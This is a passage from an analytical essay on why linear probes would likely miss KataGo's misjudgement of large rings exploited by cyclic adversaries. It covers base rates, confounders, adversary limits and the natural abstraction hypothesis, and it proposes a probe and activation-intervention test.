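Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. If they occurred in exactly 0.1% and each stayed on the board for a tenth of the game, they would appear in 1 of every 10,000 positions. This rate is only illustrative, but it is probably close to the true one.

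At this rate, a Go test set of 30,000 positions, the size that McGrath and colleagues used, would contain about three positions with rings, and about one such test set in twenty would contain none. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of positions with rings, $a$ the probe's accuracy on the rest, and $r$ its accuracy on rings. Its overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, r$$

If the probe goes from judging every ring correctly ($r=1$) to misjudging all of them ($r=0$), $A$ falls by $\varepsilon$, which is 0.01 percentage points. For a probe with 90% accuracy, chance variation between test sets of this size is much larger:

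$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.17 \text{ percentage points}$$

Suppose we knew that two programs would give the same probe accuracy on everything except rings, which one program judges correctly and the other always misjudges. A probe score two standard errors above what we expect from the second program would shift the odds towards the first by a factor of only about 1.12. In practice we don't know what accuracy to expect on everything else, so the score is even weaker evidence.

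A larger test set wouldn't solve this. With nine million positions, the chance variation would shrink to 0.01 percentage points, but a drop of that size would still look negligible. Researchers would have to score the rings separately, which would require suspecting that rings were special. Balancing the test set, as McGrath and colleagues did for yes-or-no concepts, would give equal numbers of safe and unsafe groups but wouldn't increase the number of rings.

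Testing a probe on new positions doesn't rule out a confounder if the positions come from the same kind of game, because the confounder will predict the concept there too, as McGrath and colleagues note. If Wu is right about the cyclic attack, the running totals he describes are such a confounder, because they match the number of liberties except on large rings. A probe that reads them would do well on thousands of unseen positions, and researchers would conclude that the network counts liberties.

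The researchers would be more likely to notice the problem if they looked at the largest errors, as McGrath and colleagues did with one of their probes, instead of the average. Three badly misjudged rings could easily be among the worst 15 or so errors. Someone would then have to notice what the three had in common, and the labels would have to be correct. If the researchers had used KataGo itself to label the groups as safe or unsafe, the labels would contain the network's mistake, and the rings might not show up as errors.

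An adversary changes which positions come up. Rings go from appearing in fewer than one game in a thousand to appearing in nearly every game. Wang and colleagues report that even the ten adversary losses Pelrine reviewed all contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. An error that lowers a probe's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points can therefore make KataGo lose 97% of its games.

### A correct probe and a wrong verdict

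Suppose researchers did collect a few hundred rings, and the probe judged them all correctly. KataGo could still be misjudging them.

The probe has its own weights, which researchers fit to the correct answers. If the network computes both an accurate count of liberties and an inflated one, the probe can learn to read the accurate count even if the value head uses the inflated one. Something similar happened with the forgotten puzzles in Leela, where probes could decode the winning line but the policy head selected a different move.

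Researchers need to look at the network's outputs to find out how it evaluates a position. This is fairly easy with KataGo, which predicts which player will own each point. Wang and colleagues note that this prediction plays no part in choosing moves, but it can still show how the network evaluates a particular group. If the network predicts that the points under a dead ring will stay with the ring's owner, its prediction is wrong, even if a probe classifies the ring correctly.

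The probe and the network's own prediction would usually agree in ordinary positions, so comparing them would seem unnecessary. In positions with rings, the comparison could show whether the network lacks the right information or has it but still makes the wrong prediction.

### What adversaries miss

Adversaries have the opposite limitation. They can show that a program goes wrong, but not where in its calculation the error occurs.

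Against KataGo without search, the passing adversary and the cyclic adversary had almost identical win rates, and people had to look at the games to tell the two weaknesses apart. Even then, they couldn't tell from the games whether KataGo miscounts liberties, miscounts eyes or makes some other mistake. Convolutions were a plausible cause until a transformer lost to the same attack.

A failed attack is even harder to interpret. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version of KataGo, so we can be 95% confident that its true win rate was below about 0.3%. But that limit applies only to that adversary, and the cyclic adversary later beat the same patched program.

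The nine rounds of attack and defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* provide another example. The attackers trained in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did fairly badly against their intended victims. Anyone who had stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the defence was working. The attacker from the ninth round then beat all the victims, including those three, even when the victims searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues think the three victims were no more robust than the last one, and did better because their attackers' training got stuck.

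Wang and colleagues also observe that every Go program must have some weak spots, because the game is too complex to play perfectly. A failed search for an exploit can suggest that one would be hard to find, but it can't rule one out.

### Does KataGo lack a concept that amateurs have?

Every human Go player has weak spots, so perfect judgement is too high a standard for deciding who understands the game. Tseng and colleagues propose a more reasonable standard called human robustness, which a program meets if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not.

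KataGo fails this test. Tseng and colleagues argue that people can understand the attack well enough to tell a novice how to defend against it.

They are probably right that amateurs have a concept that KataGo lacks, but their name for it, "cyclic shapes", may not be the best.

Amateurs need only the ordinary rule about liberties, which they apply to groups of any shape. KataGo has something that matches this concept on ordinary groups but not on rings. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* similarly describes it as close to the human concept, and says it generalised well enough during training but failed under attack.

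### Is it a local error in a competent player?

The same post considers the more favourable possibility that KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Wu's explanation fits this view well, because the counting method he describes works in more than 99.9% of games. Someone who judged groups correctly that often would normally be said to understand them, and human players have blind spots too.

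Readers of the post argued about whether an attacker could do the same to a human. The post's writer compared the attack to preparing for a game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, by studying his games with a computer and playing a refutation it found. The writer considered this normal preparation and thought the win would still count. A reader replied that if someone queried a simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, it would be doubtful that they had really beaten him.

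Nobody can run such an experiment on a grandmaster, so we don't know how many exploitable errors it would find. But KataGo's error differs from a typical human blind spot in that much weaker players can see it and it persists after correction. The retrained versions of KataGo kept losing to variations of the same trick, while a grandmaster who lost to a trick that any club player could explain probably would not.

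The post also describes a more worrying possibility, in which there are so many errors that every fix leaves room for a new exploit. The later experiments fall somewhere between these two possibilities. Tseng and colleagues kept finding attacks that worked, which is evidence against there being only one or two bugs. But most of the reliable attacks were cyclic, and the gift attack is the main exception. KataGo's error is local in the sense that it affects few ordinary games, but it has been much harder to remove than the word "bug" suggests.

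### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The post's title suggests that the best program isn't superhuman. Its writer argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the match score is what matters, wherever the knowledge came from. By that standard, even the best program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat it.

One reader objected that this is misleading because people were using a strategy that a computer had needed a great deal of computation to find. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. still call these programs superhuman, but they distinguish average from worst-case performance.

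The disagreement is mostly about the word. In the same discussion, a member of Wang's team gave an example that shows why a single measure of strength doesn't work here. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A player with that win rate against the world's top-rated human would be rated about 3,245, which is in the world's top 250, yet the adversary loses to weak amateurs.

It seems best to keep the word "superhuman" and say which opponents it refers to. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go. This is impressive, but it isn't a reason to expect correct judgement in positions that such opponents never create.

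### Do learners converge on the same concepts?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* also calls the result a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts because some ways of summarising it are useful to almost any learner. Liberties and living groups seem like ideal candidates for such concepts in Go, so it is surprising that KataGo didn't learn them properly.

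AlphaZero's chess network is evidence on the other side. It never saw a human game, yet it learned roughly the piece values that people teach beginners. McGrath and colleagues argued that if human concepts turn up in a system like this, they will probably turn up in others.

Several independently trained Go programs misjudge rings the way KataGo does. They seem to have converged on a similar substitute for the human concept, one that works on the groups that normally arise in their games.

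Self-play contains almost no rings, so a defender of the hypothesis could argue that a concept that ignores them is the natural one to learn from it. But people do better with large rings, even though they rarely see them either. This may be because people are taught the rule for capturing a group and can apply it step by step to an unfamiliar shape, whereas KataGo's network has to learn its judgement from examples.

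The result therefore counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, that learners' concepts agree even in situations their training hardly covered, but it gives little reason to doubt the weaker version that they agree in situations all the learners have met.

### A test that combines probes with chosen positions

Researchers could learn much more about KataGo's error by training a probe on ordinary positions, testing it on positions with rings, and then changing the activations the probe reads.

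The probe should predict whether a group is safe. Researchers should leave out groups whose status follows directly from the inputs Wu gave the network. They could label the remaining ordinary groups with long KataGo searches. For rings, they would need labels from a strong human player, or from exhaustive calculation in small positions, because KataGo's labels could be wrong.

McGrath and colleagues describe a difficulty with concepts that have a location on the board. If a network marks a capturable queen at the queen's own square, a probe with a strong penalty on its weights may look only at the squares where queens are most often captured. A probe for Go can avoid this by using the same weights at every point. If $z_s$ is the list of activations at stone $s$, the probe's reading for a group $G$ is

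$$r(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G} w^{\top} z_s + b$$

and $\sigma(r(G))$ is the predicted probability that the group is safe. The training positions should include many large, nearly surrounded groups. Otherwise the probe might fail on rings just because they are large.

The next step is to score the probe on minimal pairs. A ring and its broken version have the same status, so an accurate probe should give the same answer for both. Researchers would count the pairs in which the probe is right only about the broken version and those in which it is right only about the ring. If the ring makes no difference, the two kinds should be equally common. The three pairs that Wang and colleagues built are too few. Even if the probe failed only on the ring in all three, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. Dozens of pairs would be better, with rings of different sizes and both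 living and dead groups.

Go is well suited to minimal pairs, which are positions that differ in only one concept, because one concept can change without changing another. This can be impossible in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, where any change that lets the queen escape capture also puts the king in check.

Finally, researchers would test whether the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose the probe calls a dead ring safe and its broken version dead. The researchers can shift the activations at each of the ring's stones until the probe's reading matches that of the broken version:

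$$z'_s = z_s + \frac{r(G_{\text{broken}}) - r(G_{\text{ring}})}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\; w$$

They would then let the rest of the network run and see whether it still predicts that the ring will survive. If the probe was already right about the ring, they would strengthen its reading instead. Matching a reading from a real position reduces the risk of unnatural activations but doesn't remove it, so the researchers would still need to make random changes of the same size as a control. They should also try the method on ordinary groups, where changing a direction that the network uses ought to have a clear effect.

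The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result, assuming that KataGo itself misjudges the dead rings and judges the broken versions correctly.

| Probe on dead rings | Probe on broken versions | KataGo's prediction after the change | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Becomes correct | The network's own measure of safety fails on rings and causes the error |
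| Wrong | Right | Hardly changes | The probe reads a by-product of the error, or the network stores the same information elsewhere |
| Right | Right | Becomes correct | The network has the right answer, but something else outweighs it |
| Right | Right | Hardly changes | The right answer is present, but the network doesn't use it in this form |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | The probe doesn't work on such unusual positions, so the test says little about rings |

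The first result would be the best evidence that KataGo has a near-copy of the human concept, one that breaks down on rings. The third would favour the view that KataGo is a competent player with a local error, because the network would already contain the correct judgement. The fourth would be the most awkward for anyone who relies on probes, because the probe would score perfectly, even on rings, while KataGo went on losing them.

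Repeating the test at every layer would make it more informative. If a probe judged rings correctly at layer 15 but not at layer 26, the correct information would have been lost or changed form between those layers. If the probe failed on rings at every layer but worked on the broken versions, the network probably never computes the right answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

The closest published work seems to cover the steps separately. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* fitted probes to Go networks, while Wang and colleagues used minimal pairs without fitting a probe or changing the activations. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the stone combinations they extracted from KataGo's value network involved many stones, which suggests that looking at a few stones at a time will miss much of what the network responds to.

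The full test would take little compute compared with training an adversary. KataGo's network is public and would stay fixed, and each position needs only a few passes through it. Most of the work would be building the pairs and having a strong player check them.
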